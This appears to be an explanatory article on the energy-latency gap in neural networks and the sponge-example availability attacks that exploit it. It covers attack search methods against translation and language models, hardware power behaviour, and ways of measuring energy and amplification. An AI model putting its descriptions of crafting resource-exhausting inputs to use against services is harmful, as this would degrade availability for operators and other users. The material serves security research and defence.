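# The energy-latency gap in neural network inference, and the availability attacks it makes possible

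## What is the energy-latency gap and why does it matter for security?

The energy-latency gap is the difference in energy and time that a neural network needs to process different inputs of the same size. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues named the gap in *Sponge Examples* (2020) and showed that an attacker can search for the inputs that need the most energy or time. They called these inputs sponge examples because they soak up energy. Language models often need around 30 times as much energy and time to process sponge examples as ordinary text of the same length, and one search increased the response time of Microsoft's Azure translation service from about a millisecond to six seconds.

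The energy-latency gap is the difference in energy or time that a network needs to process inputs of the same size. Shumailov and colleagues compare texts with the same number of characters, or images with the same number of pixels, and exclude values outside the range the network normally accepts. The extra energy and time needed to process a longer document therefore don't count toward the gap. Size refers to the input as sent, so if two 50-character strings become different amounts of data inside the system, the resulting difference in energy or time does count.

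An attacker is most interested in the gap between the average case, which is the energy or time inference typically takes on ordinary inputs, and the worst case, which is the most that any input of that size can require. The worst case is hard to establish for a neural network, so *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, reserves the term for a maximum that someone has proved or exhaustively checked. Most studies run a search and report the input that took the most energy or time, so the true maximum could be higher.

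### Basic terms

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, combines them using weights that the network learned in training, and passes its results, called activations, to the next layer. Running an input through all the layers once is called a forward pass, and using a trained network to produce answers is called inference. Networks that process text first split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Operators usually run large networks on accelerators, chips such as graphics processors (GPUs) that perform many multiplications at once.

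The energy of a forward pass depends mainly on how many arithmetic operations it performs and how many times the chip fetches data from memory. If every input of a given size required the same number of operations, memory fetches and forward passes, there would be hardly any gap. But engineers have worked hard to make these numbers vary, because skipping unnecessary work saves money on typical inputs.

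Energy, power, latency and throughput are related but can change independently. Power is the rate at which a chip uses energy, in watts. Energy, in joules, is average power multiplied by time. A GPU that draws 250 watts for a tenth of a second uses 25 joules. An input that keeps it at 250 watts for three seconds uses 750 joules, but would not trigger an alarm for spikes in power. Latency is the time between a request and its answer, including time in a queue. Throughput is the number of requests a system completes per second, and a server that groups requests into batches can have high throughput while each user waits longer. An overheated chip lowers its clock speed, which reduces power but makes the run take longer, and Shumailov and colleagues observed that total energy rose when this happened.

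### Availability as a security property

Security engineers traditionally protect three properties of a system: confidentiality (secrets stay secret), integrity (data and results are correct), and availability (authorized users can use the system when they need it). Research on attacks against machine learning has mostly dealt with the first two. The best-known attack, the adversarial example, is an input altered to make a network give a wrong answer, which violates integrity. Attempts to extract training data from a model threaten confidentiality.

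*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), defines an availability breakdown as deliberate interference that disrupts other users' "timely and reliable access" to a system's services. Sponge examples fit that definition even if every answer is correct. Gu and colleagues point out that attackers often try to keep the answers correct, because an operator who monitors only accuracy may then miss the attack.

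Efficiency work makes the energy-latency gap a security problem. Chip designers and software engineers optimise for the typical workload, and an optimisation that lowers average energy use or latency without lowering the maximum widens the gap. The savings depend on typical inputs, but an attacker can choose some of the inputs to a public service. Shumailov and colleagues compare this with Spectre, an attack that exploited the way processors execute some instructions before determining whether they are needed.

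### The algorithmic complexity attack

Attackers exploited the distance between average and worst case long before they turned to neural networks. Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, did it with hash tables, a structure that programs use to store and look up items quickly. A hash function turns each item into a number, and the number determines which of many "buckets" the item goes into. Normally the items spread out evenly, each bucket holds only a few, and inserting *n* items takes time proportional to *n*. But suppose all the items land in the same bucket. Before adding a new one, the program has to check it against everything already there, so the total number of comparisons is

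0 + 1 + 2 + … + (*n* − 1) = *n*(*n* − 1)/2,

which grows with the square of *n*. For random items and *b* buckets, the probability that this happens by chance is (1/*b*)^(*n*−1), which is negligible. An attacker who knows the hash function can arrange it on purpose.

Crosby and Wallach needed only 30 minutes on a 450 MHz processor to find 46 short strings that left the hash function of the Perl programming language in its starting state. Joining any three of these gives another colliding string, so they had 46³, or about 97,000, strings of 24 characters. They then prepared a similar set for a newer version of Perl with a different hash function, and fed both sets to both versions. Each version took almost two hours to process the strings designed for it and about two seconds to process the other set. This closely resembles the comparison that defines the energy-latency gap, because the two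 sets contained roughly the same number of strings, all of the same length, and differed only in the work they caused.

Their other results varied a lot. A dedicated server running the intrusion detection system Bro dropped as much as 71% of its traffic after six minutes of an attack that used less bandwidth than a dial-up modem. The web cache Squid took only about 38% longer than usual. The harm from a bad worst case depends on how much of its time the system spends on the vulnerable step.

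Regular expressions, the patterns that programs use to search and check text, have a similar weakness. Many matching engines backtrack, which means they try one way of fitting the pattern to the text and, if it fails, try another. With certain patterns the number of ways doubles with each additional character, so 30 more characters mean about a billion times as many attempts. In 2019 an expression of this kind brought down Cloudflare's web application firewall, and the company later moved to an engine that does not backtrack.

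Gu and colleagues regard attacks on the energy-latency gap as the same type of attack as Crosby and Wallach's hash collisions, specialised to learned models. The two are similar, but they differ in how attackers find harmful inputs and how many they need. Crosby and Wallach could calculate collisions from the hash function, but nobody can tell from a network's weights which sentence will take the most computation to translate. Attackers therefore have to search for such inputs, as do defenders who want to know the worst case. A single sponge example also takes a lot of computation by itself, whereas colliding strings do damage only when thousands of them share a hash table.

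The weakness is also harder to fix in a neural network than in a hash table. For hash tables, Crosby and Wallach recommend universal hashing, in which the program picks its hash function at random from a large family so that an attacker cannot predict which inputs will collide. The table still gives the same answers. In a neural network, however, the variable work is often part of producing the answer. A limit that stops a translation from running on for thousands of words will also cut off some long translations that the user wanted.

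### What falls outside the subject

A conventional denial-of-service attack exhausts a network's bandwidth or connections, usually by volume, and operators respond by limiting the rate and size of requests. A sponge example passes both limits because it is a well-formed request of ordinary size. Request flooding and oversized inputs also increase the load on a system, but neither relies on differences between inputs of equal size, and Gu and colleagues exclude both from the mechanism they study. They also exclude naturally hard inputs because no attacker is involved, though these inputs are evidence that the gap exists in normal use. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes a different crime, in which intruders use stolen credentials to run up cloud bills in the hundreds of thousands on other people's model accounts, without needing unusual inputs.

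### Attackers and victims

An attacker's options depend on their access to the model, and Shumailov and colleagues distinguish three levels. A white-box attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters, and can calculate how a change to the input affects the computation inside it. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights can mount a white-box attack on any service that runs it unchanged. A black-box attacker doesn't know the architecture or parameters, but can send queries and measure how long they take or how much energy they use. This attacker can search by trial and error, starting with a pool of random inputs, keeping the tenth that take the most time or energy, recombining and altering them, and repeating the process. A blind attacker can neither inspect nor measure the model, and has to reuse sponge examples found on another one.

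Access to the target model made a large difference in their translation experiments. Sponge examples raised energy or time by 26 to 43 times on the model they were optimised for, but by only 1.6 to 3.3 times on other translation models. A blind attack is therefore much weaker, though it does better than the Perl strings, which had no such effect on the version they were not made for. All of these experiments assume that nobody limits the attacker's rate of queries, which is generous to the attacker, and that the system handles one input at a time, which leaves out any harm that requests do to one another.

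Victims differ in which quantity hurts them:

- **A shared cloud service** cares about throughput and about the latency of its other users. A provider that charges a flat price per query, calculated from average cost, also loses money on every expensive one. Charging by the token, as many language model providers now do, returns part of the bill to the sender.
- **A battery-powered device** cares about total energy. If a sensor's model uses ten times the energy its designers budgeted for, the battery will die long before the mission ends, even if no single answer comes noticeably late.
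- **A real-time controller**, such as the one in a self-driving car, cares about deadlines. Doubling the latency may be harmless if there is slack and dangerous if there is none. The sponge researchers' own summary, Light Blue Touchpaper's *How to jam neural networks*, mentions radar as another possible target and advises engineers of real-time systems to pay more attention to worst-case behaviour.

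Suppose a cloud translation service runs on one accelerator, processes requests one at a time in order of arrival, and sets no limit on the work per request. An ordinary request takes 0.1 seconds, so the machine can complete ten per second. The operator expects a steady seven per second and considers the remaining 30% of capacity a comfortable margin.

Now suppose one request takes 3 seconds, 30 times as long as an ordinary one. While the machine processes it, 21 ordinary requests queue up, which is 2.1 seconds of work. New requests keep coming, so the machine can reduce the queue by only 0.3 seconds of work per second. It needs another 7 seconds to catch up, and by then the slow request has delayed about 70 others.

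An attacker who sends such a request every ten seconds uses up the whole margin. If the attacker sends one every five seconds, the accelerator receives 0.7 + 0.6 = 1.3 seconds of work each second, and after ten minutes a new request has three minutes of work ahead of it. The expensive requests make up less than 3% of the traffic. Creating the same overload with ordinary requests would take six more per second, nearly doubling the traffic, which is far easier to spot. To handle the worst case, in which all seven requests per second take 3 seconds each, the operator would need 21 accelerators, nearly all of them idle on a normal day.

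### Official classifications

Vassilev and colleagues list energy-latency attacks (NISTAML.014) as a type of availability violation and note that attackers need only black-box access. The entry appears only under predictive AI, their term for systems such as classifiers. Under generative AI, the index of availability violations lists data poisoning and two forms of prompt injection (instructions an attacker inserts into a model's input) but not energy-latency attacks, although the largest effects have appeared in text generation. The omission may not be deliberate. In June 2025, NIST added a note to its web page for their report about an error on the page where the generative AI index begins.

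MITRE, a US nonprofit that catalogues attackers' techniques, added sponge examples to its framework for AI after Shumailov and colleagues reported their results to Microsoft. In release 2026.07 of the framework, now called *ATLAS* (2020), the problem appears in two places, according to the harm done. "Denial of AI Service" covers attempts to degrade or shut down a service, either with a flood of requests or with inputs that demand a lot of useless computation. "Cost Harvesting" covers attempts to run up the victim's bill, either with many cheap queries or with a few costly ones. MITRE names sponge examples under the costly kind, "Resource-Intensive Queries", which also includes very long inputs and so is broader than the energy-latency gap. It grades "Denial of AI Service" as "Demonstrated" and "Resource-Intensive Queries" as "Feasible". It gives neither the grade "Realized", which it gives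 to the poisoning of training data.

MITRE's description of resource-intensive queries to generative models cites the 2025 Top 10 for LLM Applications from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses. OWASP calls the problem "unbounded consumption", which emphasizes the missing limit rather than the type of input.

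## Why can two inputs of the same size cost different amounts?

A chip's power has a static and a dynamic part, so the energy it uses for a run is

energy = (static power + dynamic power) × time.

Static power comes mainly from current that leaks through transistors even when they do no work, and the leakage grows as the chip heats up. Dynamic power comes from transistors switching on and off. It is proportional to

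α × C × V² × f,

where α is the activity, meaning the share of the circuit that switches in a typical clock cycle. C is the capacitance, a measure of how much charge the wires and gates take up when they switch, V is the supply voltage, and f is the clock frequency in cycles per second.

The capacitance depends on the chip's design, so no input can change it. Shumailov and colleagues list four terms that an attacker can influence: activity, time, frequency and temperature. Sponge examples directly affect activity and time, because both depend on how many operations and memory fetches the model performs. Frequency and temperature change indirectly, as the chip's power management reacts to the load, and voltage changes along with frequency.

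Frequency multiplied by time is the number of clock cycles, so a run's dynamic energy is proportional to α × C × V² × the number of cycles. At a given voltage, an input can raise this energy by making more of the circuit switch in each cycle or by making the run take more cycles.

### Four causes

Four features of hardware and networks make these quantities depend on the input. Ordered by how far they can usually raise the cost, from least to most, they are:

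1. The same operations can cause different electrical activity. The chip performs an identical sequence of multiplications for both inputs, but more bits change along the way for one of them. In published measurements the effect on energy stays below a factor of two.
2. The hardware can skip operations. Some accelerators leave out multiplications by zero, so an input that produces fewer zeros inside the network costs more, up to the cost of doing every multiplication. Gu and colleagues note that ordinary GPU software generally does not skip scattered zeros.
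3. The network can choose between paths. It may stop at an early layer once it is confident, or send each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. The most an input can do to a network that stops early is to make it run every layer.
4. A loop or a list can have a length that depends on the data. A language model generates tokens until it produces an end-of-sequence token, and an object detector has to compare however many candidate boxes it has found. The size of the input does not limit either number, so the cost can rise until it reaches a cap that someone has set.

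The 30-fold increases that Shumailov and colleagues measured on language models came mainly from longer token sequences, both inside the model and in its output. Differences in electrical activity have a much smaller effect, but they are the most general of the four causes because they occur even in a network that does exactly the same arithmetic for every input.

### Different power for the same operations

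Most of the work in a neural network is matrix multiplication, in which a layer multiplies a table of activations by a table of weights. The number of operations depends only on the dimensions of the tables, but the energy also depends on the numbers in them, because a logic gate uses dynamic energy when its inputs change. If a circuit multiplies 2.0 by 0.5 twice in a row, the bits on its input wires don't change the second time, so little switches. If the next two numbers are unrelated to the last two, many of the bits flip.

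Bhalachandra, Austin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power*, measured the difference on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre GPU with a power limit of 400 watts. They multiplied two matrices of 16,384 by 16,384 numbers a hundred times. With the same value in every position of a matrix, the GPU drew about 239 watts and performed 19.4 trillion operations per second. With random values it drew about 398 watts, 67% more, and performed 18.6 trillion operations per second, so each multiplication took about 4% longer. The energy ratio is the product of the two effects:

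(398 / 239) × (19.4 / 18.6) ≈ 1.67 × 1.04 ≈ 1.74.

In absolute terms, one multiplication used about 108 joules with fixed values and about 188 joules with random ones.

Further tests by the same group suggest that power depends less on the values themselves than on how they change from one row or column to the next. When half of a matrix was random and half was zero, power rose as the researchers mixed the two halves more finely. At the finest mixture, the GPU drew as much power as with a fully random matrix. A checkerboard of zeros and a single repeated value also brought the GPU close to its power limit, because neighbouring entries always differed.

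In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, Gregersen, Patel and Choukse (2024) tried many more patterns on another A100, this one with a 300-watt limit, and found that they changed power by up to 38%. The GPU drew less power when the values in the matrices came from a small set, were sorted, or shared most of their bits. The spread of the values made no significant difference. Adding zeros to an unsorted matrix lowered power, but adding them to a sorted one raised it until about 30 to 40% of the entries were zero. For a given number format, the running time stayed the same to within microseconds across all these patterns. The researchers repeated several of the tests on three other GPUs and saw the same trends, though they were weaker on one of them, a Quadro RTX 6000.

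Gregersen and colleagues hypothesize that bit flips cause the differences. In their experiments, power tended to fall when the numbers being multiplied had more bits in common, though there were exceptions. *Hot Pixels* (2023), a study of information leaks from GPUs, provides more direct evidence because its workload varied the number of bits that changed between successive values. On a GPU whose clock stayed at 1.92 GHz, that number had a correlation of 0.96 with power and 0.91 with temperature.

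The most recent measurements suggest that the values in a matrix multiplication can have a large effect on how long it takes. Tao, Bhagia and colleagues (2026), in *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training*, found this by accident while comparing two ways of moving data between GPUs. One seemed to make the matrix multiplications faster, until they noticed that the two programs had filled the weights with different numbers. They then timed multiplications on an NVIDIA B300, changing only the weight values. The grouped version of the multiplication performs eight separate products in one call.

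| Weight values | Grouped multiplication | Single multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Random, normal distribution | 31.1 ms | 24.7 ms |
| Random, uniform distribution | 31.7 ms | 25.8 ms |
| Random sign, fixed magnitude | 26.0 ms | 24.2 ms |
| One constant value | 20.6 ms | 24.4 ms |
| All zeros | 18.9 ms | 19.4 ms |

Replacing normally distributed weights with zeros cut the time by 39% in the grouped case and by 21% in the single case. These are medians of five calls in one run. Tao and colleagues did not record power or clock speed, so they do not commit to a cause.

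### How a power limit turns extra power into delay

The three studies seem to disagree about whether the data affect running time. One found a 4% difference, one found none, and one found up to 39%. Power limits can explain much of the disagreement. When a workload would exceed a GPU's maximum sustained power, the firmware throttles the chip, lowering its clock frequency and voltage until power is within the limit. The workload still needs about the same number of cycles, but each cycle takes longer.

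Suppose a chip has a limit of 400 watts, of which 100 watts are static, and an input would need 500 watts at full clock speed. To stay within the limit, the chip has to cut dynamic power from 400 watts to 300. If the voltage stayed the same, the clock would have to slow by 25%, and the run would take 33% longer. If the voltage fell in proportion to the clock, dynamic power would fall with the cube of the clock speed, so slowing the clock by 9% would be enough, and the run would take 10% longer. Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) found in *Joule is FLOP* that on current GPUs at the limit, the voltage falls much less than the clock does, so the real delay is between these two figures.

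Liu and colleagues approximate the running time of a chip at its power limit as energy divided by that limit. They tested this by writing a matrix multiplication program for NVIDIA's B200 that moves less data inside the chip. It needed 0.6% more clock cycles than the best version in NVIDIA's library, but used 5.6% less energy and finished about 5% sooner. An input that raises energy by a few per cent on a chip at its power limit should therefore delay the answer by a few per cent.

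The formula does not apply below the power limit. Ujeniya's *Power/Frequency characteristics of compute bound codes on A40, A100 and H100 GPU* compares random, steadily increasing and constant data on three GPUs and finds a different result on each. An A40 drew its full 300 watts in all three cases and ran slowest on random data. An A100 kept its clock at 1,410 MHz in all three, so the data changed only its power. An H100 limited by its operators to 500 watts throttled, and the data again changed its speed.

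This fits the earlier results. Gregersen and colleagues chose matrices of 2,048 by 2,048 because larger ones made their GPU throttle, which explains why they saw no change in time. Bhalachandra and colleagues' A100 averaged 398 watts on random data, just under its 400-watt limit, so it had probably just begun to slow down. When they repeated the comparison on a 64-core AMD processor, random data raised power by 19%, to about two thirds of the processor's limit, and the time stayed almost the same.

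The explanation is plausible but incomplete for Tao and colleagues' B300. In a separate stress test, they held the same type of GPU at its power limit, and its clock fell from 1,174 to 960 MHz and its throughput by about 15%. However, that test varied the shape of the matrices, not their values. The timing run lasted only a fraction of a second, but Liu and colleagues found that energy governs speed on the B200 even in the first few hundred milliseconds, when the chip tolerates about 1,100 watts instead of 1,000. It is harder to explain why a constant value cut the time for the grouped multiplication by a third but barely changed the time for the single one, since less switching should have helped both.

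The delay can be much larger on other hardware. Kuruppu, Dangi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Impact of Physical Non-Idealities on Kernel Performance*, ran matrix multiplications on Wormhole, a Tenstorrent AI accelerator limited to 85 watts per chip. With all 64 cores busy at high precision, the clock fell to 57% of its normal speed. At a lower precision, which uses less energy per operation, it fell only to 86%. The experiment varied precision and the number of cores, so it doesn't measure how much different data would matter, but it shows that energy per operation can strongly affect speed once a chip reaches its power limit.

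Many workloads never reach the power limit because they spend most of their time waiting for memory, which leaves much of the arithmetic hardware idle. Ujeniya, Eitzinger and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era*, found that an H100 needed only about 350 of its 700 watts to reach its full memory speed. In such programs, extra switching would increase energy use but not latency, unless the operator had set a much lower power limit.

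Heat can also trigger throttling. The GPU that Shumailov and colleagues used starts to slow down at 84 °C, and their sponge examples sometimes heated it past that point or even crashed its drivers. The energy equation explains the rise in total energy they observed during throttling, because the GPU draws static power throughout a run and a longer run therefore uses more static energy. Lower voltage, however, reduces energy use. Ujeniya and colleagues found that the H100 and its successor, the H200, generally did more computation per joule under tighter power limits, although the H200 lost this advantage at 200 watts. Throttling therefore always lengthens a run, but it can either raise or lower the energy used.

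### What an attacker has to control

The factor of 1.74 compares random numbers with a matrix in which every entry is the same. No trained network has weights like that, and Tao and colleagues warn against using zeros and constants in place of realistic values. An attacker needs inputs that take more time or energy than ordinary ones, and ordinary data may already be close to the maximum. In their table, the slowest weights took only 2% longer than normally distributed ones in the grouped multiplication and 4% longer in the single multiplication. Electrical activity alone therefore probably gives an attacker an amplification factor much smaller than 1.74.

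The experimenters could also choose the numbers in the matrices directly, but someone who sends a request to a network cannot. The weights were fixed in training, and after the first layer the activations are the outputs of earlier layers. To increase bit flips deep inside the network, an attacker would need an input whose effects persist through those layers.

*Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes Hertzbleed, an attack that steals cryptographic keys from Intel and AMD processors. The attacker constructs inputs that cause thousands of high-power or low-power operations, depending on whether a guess about one bit of the key is correct. The processor adjusts its clock speed in response, so the attacker can recover the whole key remotely from the response times. To make a service unavailable, however, an attacker needs a difference large enough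 to use up its spare capacity, not just one large enough to measure.

An attacker can therefore exploit the energy-latency gap only if the computation depends on the data and the attacker can steer it towards using more energy or time. Some variation is beyond anyone's control. Gregersen and colleagues saw power shift by up to 10 watts when the cloud provider moved their virtual machine, which they attribute to small manufacturing differences between GPUs. The number of tokens a translation model produces is much easier to influence, because the sender chooses the text and can measure how long the reply takes.

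An attacker can steer a model into heavy computation without controlling its input. Gu and colleagues distinguish the resource-intensive stage of a computation from the channel through which an attacker reaches it, and the same stage often has several channels. A language model may fail to stop generating text because someone crafted a prompt, poisoned its training data or flipped bits in its stored weights. If a company uses a model only to summarise its own archive, some documents may take thirty times as much computation as others of the same length, but an outsider can exploit this only by getting a document into the archive or tampering with the model.

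## How are the energy and time of a single input measured?

A clock is enough to measure how long an input takes to process. Energy is harder to measure, because most GPUs update their power or energy readings only about ten times a second and many inputs take less than a tenth of a second. Researchers use processor counters, GPU sensors, external meters and simulators, which can give quite different energy values for the same input.

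### Processor counters and external meters

Intel processors have energy counters called Running Average Power Limit (RAPL). They cover the processor and its memory and update about 1,000 times a second, according to *PowerSensor3* (van der Vlugt, Oostrum and colleagues, 2025). Because the counters include energy used by other programs, *Joule-Profiler* (2026) treats RAPL readings as an upper bound on the energy of the program under test. The paper recommends keeping the machine otherwise idle and subtracting the energy it uses at rest.

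Subtracting idle energy also changes ratios. If two runs of equal length use 100 and 120 joules, and 60 joules of each are idle energy, the second uses 1.2 times as much as the first before the subtraction and 1.5 times as much after it.

An external meter sits between the power supply and the device. Meters that measure a whole computer typically take one to ten readings per second, which is too few to measure a single input. PowerSensor3, an open-source meter built by van der Vlugt and colleagues, takes 20,000 readings per second, and its parts cost less than €100. Its worst-case error is between 1.2 and 7 watts, depending on the sensor. Installing an external meter takes some work because a graphics card can draw up to 75 watts through its slot as well as power through its cables, and the meter has to measure both. People who rent GPUs in the cloud usually can't attach a meter at all.

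### GPU sensors

NVIDIA GPUs have a built-in power sensor, which programs read through the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML). Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested these readings on more than 70 GPUs and compared some of them with an external meter. On the A100 and H100, the sensor measures power for only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. Four runs of the same program on an A100 gave power readings between 80 and 200 watts, depending on which part of the run the sensor measured. The H100's default reading is an average over the past second, so for a short job it mostly reflects what the GPU was doing beforehand.

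The sensors also have a calibration error of about 5%, or 35 watts on a GPU drawing 700, although NVIDIA's documentation lists the error as a flat 5 watts. On any one GPU, the error is nearly proportional to the power drawn, so comparing two inputs on the same GPU is much more reliable than comparing them on different GPUs.

When Yang and colleagues ran each of nine workloads once and accepted the readings, their energy figures were off by 39% on average. A more careful procedure reduced the error to about 5%:

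1. Run the program 32 times in a row, or for at least five seconds.
2. If the sensor measures only part of the time, add eight short pauses so that it catches different parts of the program.
3. Repeat the whole trial four times, with random delays in between.
4. Discard readings from the period when power is still rising, and correct for the sensor's delay.

Many NVIDIA GPUs also have a counter that adds up energy since the driver started, but it doesn't solve the problem of short jobs. *Energy-Aware Performance Characterization of Kokkos Kernels Across Precision Levels* (2026) found that it updated every 100 milliseconds on two H100s, and did not directly measure anything shorter than 101 milliseconds. During a 20-millisecond forward pass, the counter may not change, or may change by an amount that includes energy used by earlier work.

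The usual method is to repeat the same computation and divide the total energy by the number of repetitions. *MelT* (2026) did this for audio processing and got within 1% of the result from multiplying power by time. Both readings came from the GPU, so they could share a calibration error. *Kareus* (2026), a system for saving energy in training, repeats each piece of work for five seconds and then lets the GPU cool for another five, because a warm chip draws more power. These methods give a good average for an input that someone can replay in a laboratory, but they can't isolate the energy of one request on a server that is processing many others at the same time.

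The energy counter is also missing from some hardware. *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026) reports that data-centre GPUs have the counter but the workstation and consumer cards most academic groups own do not. *The Energy Blind Spot* (2026) describes a search for seven kinds of energy interface on the ASUS Ascent GX10, a small computer with an NVIDIA GPU. Only the GPU power reading worked, so software on that machine could not measure the processor's energy use.

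### Simulators

A simulator can estimate an input's energy without measuring a chip. It counts the operations and memory accesses the input causes and multiplies each count by a fixed energy. Shumailov and colleagues simulated an accelerator that skips multiplications by zero, using 3.7 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) for a multiplication and 1,950 for fetching a 32-bit number from main memory. One fetch therefore adds as much to the estimate as about 527 multiplications.

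The simulator gives the same result every time, so it can show differences between inputs that measurement noise would hide on a real GPU. But its energy figures are based on an old 45-nanometre manufacturing process and a simplified memory system, and it can't estimate time reliably. It is better for ranking inputs by energy use than for predicting how much energy they would use on real hardware.

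### What the sponge researchers learned about measuring

Shumailov and colleagues used RAPL, NVML and their simulator, and found images hardest to measure. Classifying one image used too little energy for the GPU tools to resolve. The GPU also repeatedly heated up, slowed down, cooled and sped up again. Its energy readings had a standard deviation of more than 15%, while the differences the researchers were looking for were only a few per cent.

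They had more success on a processor running MobileNet, a small image classifier. They first processed about 30,000 images to let the temperature settle, then shuffled ordinary, random and sponge images together and used a statistical test to check whether the groups differed. Sponge images used 1.5% more energy than ordinary ones. Detecting this reliably took about 100 measurements per group, or about 300 when the temperature was unstable, so a single measurement could not have told the groups apart.

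In a black-box search against a translation model, energy measurements were less noisy than time measurements, which depended on the state of the hardware. The researchers attribute this to the chip switching between performance modes to keep useful work per joule roughly constant. A remote attacker can usually measure only time, so the noise makes the search harder, but searches using time still succeeded in their experiments.

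An attack's effect can also look different depending on whether we measure energy or time. On one language task with 50-character inputs, sponge examples used 26.6 times as much GPU energy as ordinary text but took 20.6 times as long. On another task with 30-character inputs, they used 28% more energy but finished 18% sooner. Results also differed by up to a factor of 10 between two servers with similar configurations, so comparing an attack on one with ordinary inputs on the other could be very misleading.

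### The amplification factor

Gu and colleagues define the amplification factor as

amplification factor = *M*(attack input) / median of *M* over matched benign inputs,

where *M* is the quantity of interest, such as joules, milliseconds or generated tokens. The benign inputs have to run on the same model and hardware, with the same settings, batch size and number of simultaneous requests. They should also match the attack in type of task and ordinary length. If the attacker made the input by altering an ordinary one, the original replaces the median.

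Suppose five ordinary requests of the same length take 80, 90, 100, 130 and 600 milliseconds. An attacker alters the one that takes 130 milliseconds, and the new version takes 900. The factor depends heavily on the baseline:

| Baseline | Time | Amplification factor |
|---|---|---|
| Fastest request | 80 ms | 11.3 |
| Median | 100 ms | 9.0 |
| Original of the attack input | 130 ms | 6.9 |
| Mean | 200 ms | 4.5 |
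| Slowest request | 600 ms | 1.5 |

Under Gu and colleagues' definition, the correct answer here is 6.9. It would be 9.0 if the attacker had written the request from scratch. Using the mean gives only half that, because one slow request doubles the mean.

Gu and colleagues add three rules. First, researchers must not choose the baseline by the quantity under attack. For example, if they pick only benign requests with answers as long as the attack's, they might be left with just the 600-millisecond one and conclude that the attack barely works. Second, timing one attack input a thousand times measures the noise in the clock, not how well other attack inputs would work. Third, dividing many attack results by one fixed median does not produce a distribution of paired ratios, because the inputs are not paired.

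When the median is zero, as when a detector finds no objects in an empty scene, the factor is undefined and researchers should report the absolute change. A very small baseline can also make the factor very large. The 6,000-fold slowdown of Microsoft's translator is the ratio of the slowest response in the attack to a mean of about one millisecond for ordinary text. If that mean had been half a millisecond higher, the same six-second response would have been a 4,000-fold slowdown.

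The number of simultaneous requests matters especially for language models, because a server can share much of the work among requests. In *Benchmarking Energy Efficiency of Large Language Models Using vLLM* (2025), energy per request fell as more requests arrived together and levelled off at about 100. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) compares published figures for Llama 3.1 70B, adjusted for numerical precision. A test without batching gave about 1.01 watt-hours per query, while tests closer to production conditions gave 0.04 to 0.05. If an attack is measured alone and the baseline on a busy server, the attack could therefore appear to multiply energy per query by 20 or more even if it had no effect.

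### Work proxies

Many researchers avoid these difficulties by using a work proxy, a count that stands in for energy or time. The survey *Energy-Latency Attacks* (Brachemi Meftah, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2025) lists attacks that maximise the number of active layers, calls to a text decoder, or candidate boxes that remain after filtering in an object detector. Such counts are exact, easy to reproduce, and easier to optimise than a noisy power reading.

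But a large increase in the count may cause a much smaller increase in time. Gu and colleagues cite Groundswell, an attack on object detectors that raised the number of candidate boxes from 101 to about 19,000, a factor of 188. The total time rose from 15.2 to 41.4 milliseconds, a factor of 2.7, because each extra box added little more than a microsecond and the rest of the detector's work did not grow in proportion.

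Token counts can mislead in the same way. Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, describe the energy of a batch of requests as

energy = fixed energy + number of output steps × energy per step.

The fixed part includes reading the prompt. In one test, a small Llama model ran on an H200 with long prompts, 16 requests at a time, and every answer was forced to an exact length. Going from 10 to 512 output tokens per request, a 51-fold increase, raised the total energy only fivefold, from 1.19 to 5.93 kilojoules. Energy per token fell from 7.46 to 0.72 joules, so an operator who monitored only that number would have seen a large improvement while total energy use rose.

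In other cases, energy use rises faster than the number of tokens. In *Where Do the Joules Go?*, Chung, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran the model Qwen 3 32B on ordinary conversation and on problem solving with step-by-step reasoning. The reasoning answers had 11 times as many tokens but used 23 times as much energy. Longer answers take up more memory, so the server could process only 128 at once instead of 512, and each token used about twice as much energy. *How Do Prompt Variations Affect Energy Consumption in On-Device LLMs?* (2026) found that more demanding prompts also tended to raise the energy per generated token on mobile devices.

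### Tail latency, useful throughput and slack

An average response time can hide a few very slow requests, so operators also track percentiles. Half of all requests finish within the p50, or median, and 99% finish within the p99. The difference is small for a network that does the same work on every input. *GDEV-AI* (2026) timed ResNet-50, an image classifier, on a recent Intel server processor and measured a median of 24.8 milliseconds and a p99 of 25.0.

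For shared services, Gu and colleagues recommend measuring p50, p95 and p99 latency with and without the attack, including the delays of other users. They also recommend measuring goodput, which counts only the requests that the system completes successfully. If a server finishes ten requests per second but three of the responses arrive after their users have given up, its goodput is seven requests per second. These measurements compare whole workloads instead of single inputs, because the results also depend on when requests arrive and how the server schedules them.

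For a system with deadlines, the important quantity is slack:

slack = deadline − completion time.

A result with negative slack is late, and its tardiness is how late it is. In Groundswell's evaluation, the deadline was 30 milliseconds, and the detector had 14.8 milliseconds of slack without the attack. The strongest version of the attack made it 11.4 milliseconds late, but a milder one, with 13,000 candidate boxes, left 6 milliseconds of slack. Gu and colleagues suggest reporting the increase in the share of missed deadlines as a difference instead of a ratio, because a well-designed system misses almost none in normal use.

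### How much do ordinary requests vary?

Companies usually publish one figure for a typical request. Oviedo and colleagues list 0.24 watt-hours for Google's Gemini and 0.34 for ChatGPT. They estimate a median of 0.31 watt-hours per request for large language models in production, with the middle half of requests between 0.16 and 0.60. For long reasoning requests, the median is 3.91 watt-hours.

The most expensive requests are far above these medians. Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled a mixture of chat, coding, document and reasoning requests:

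| Modelled request | Energy |
|---|---|
| Median | 0.297 Wh |
| Mean | 0.797 Wh |
| 95th percentile | 2.776 Wh |
| 99th percentile | 8.624 Wh |

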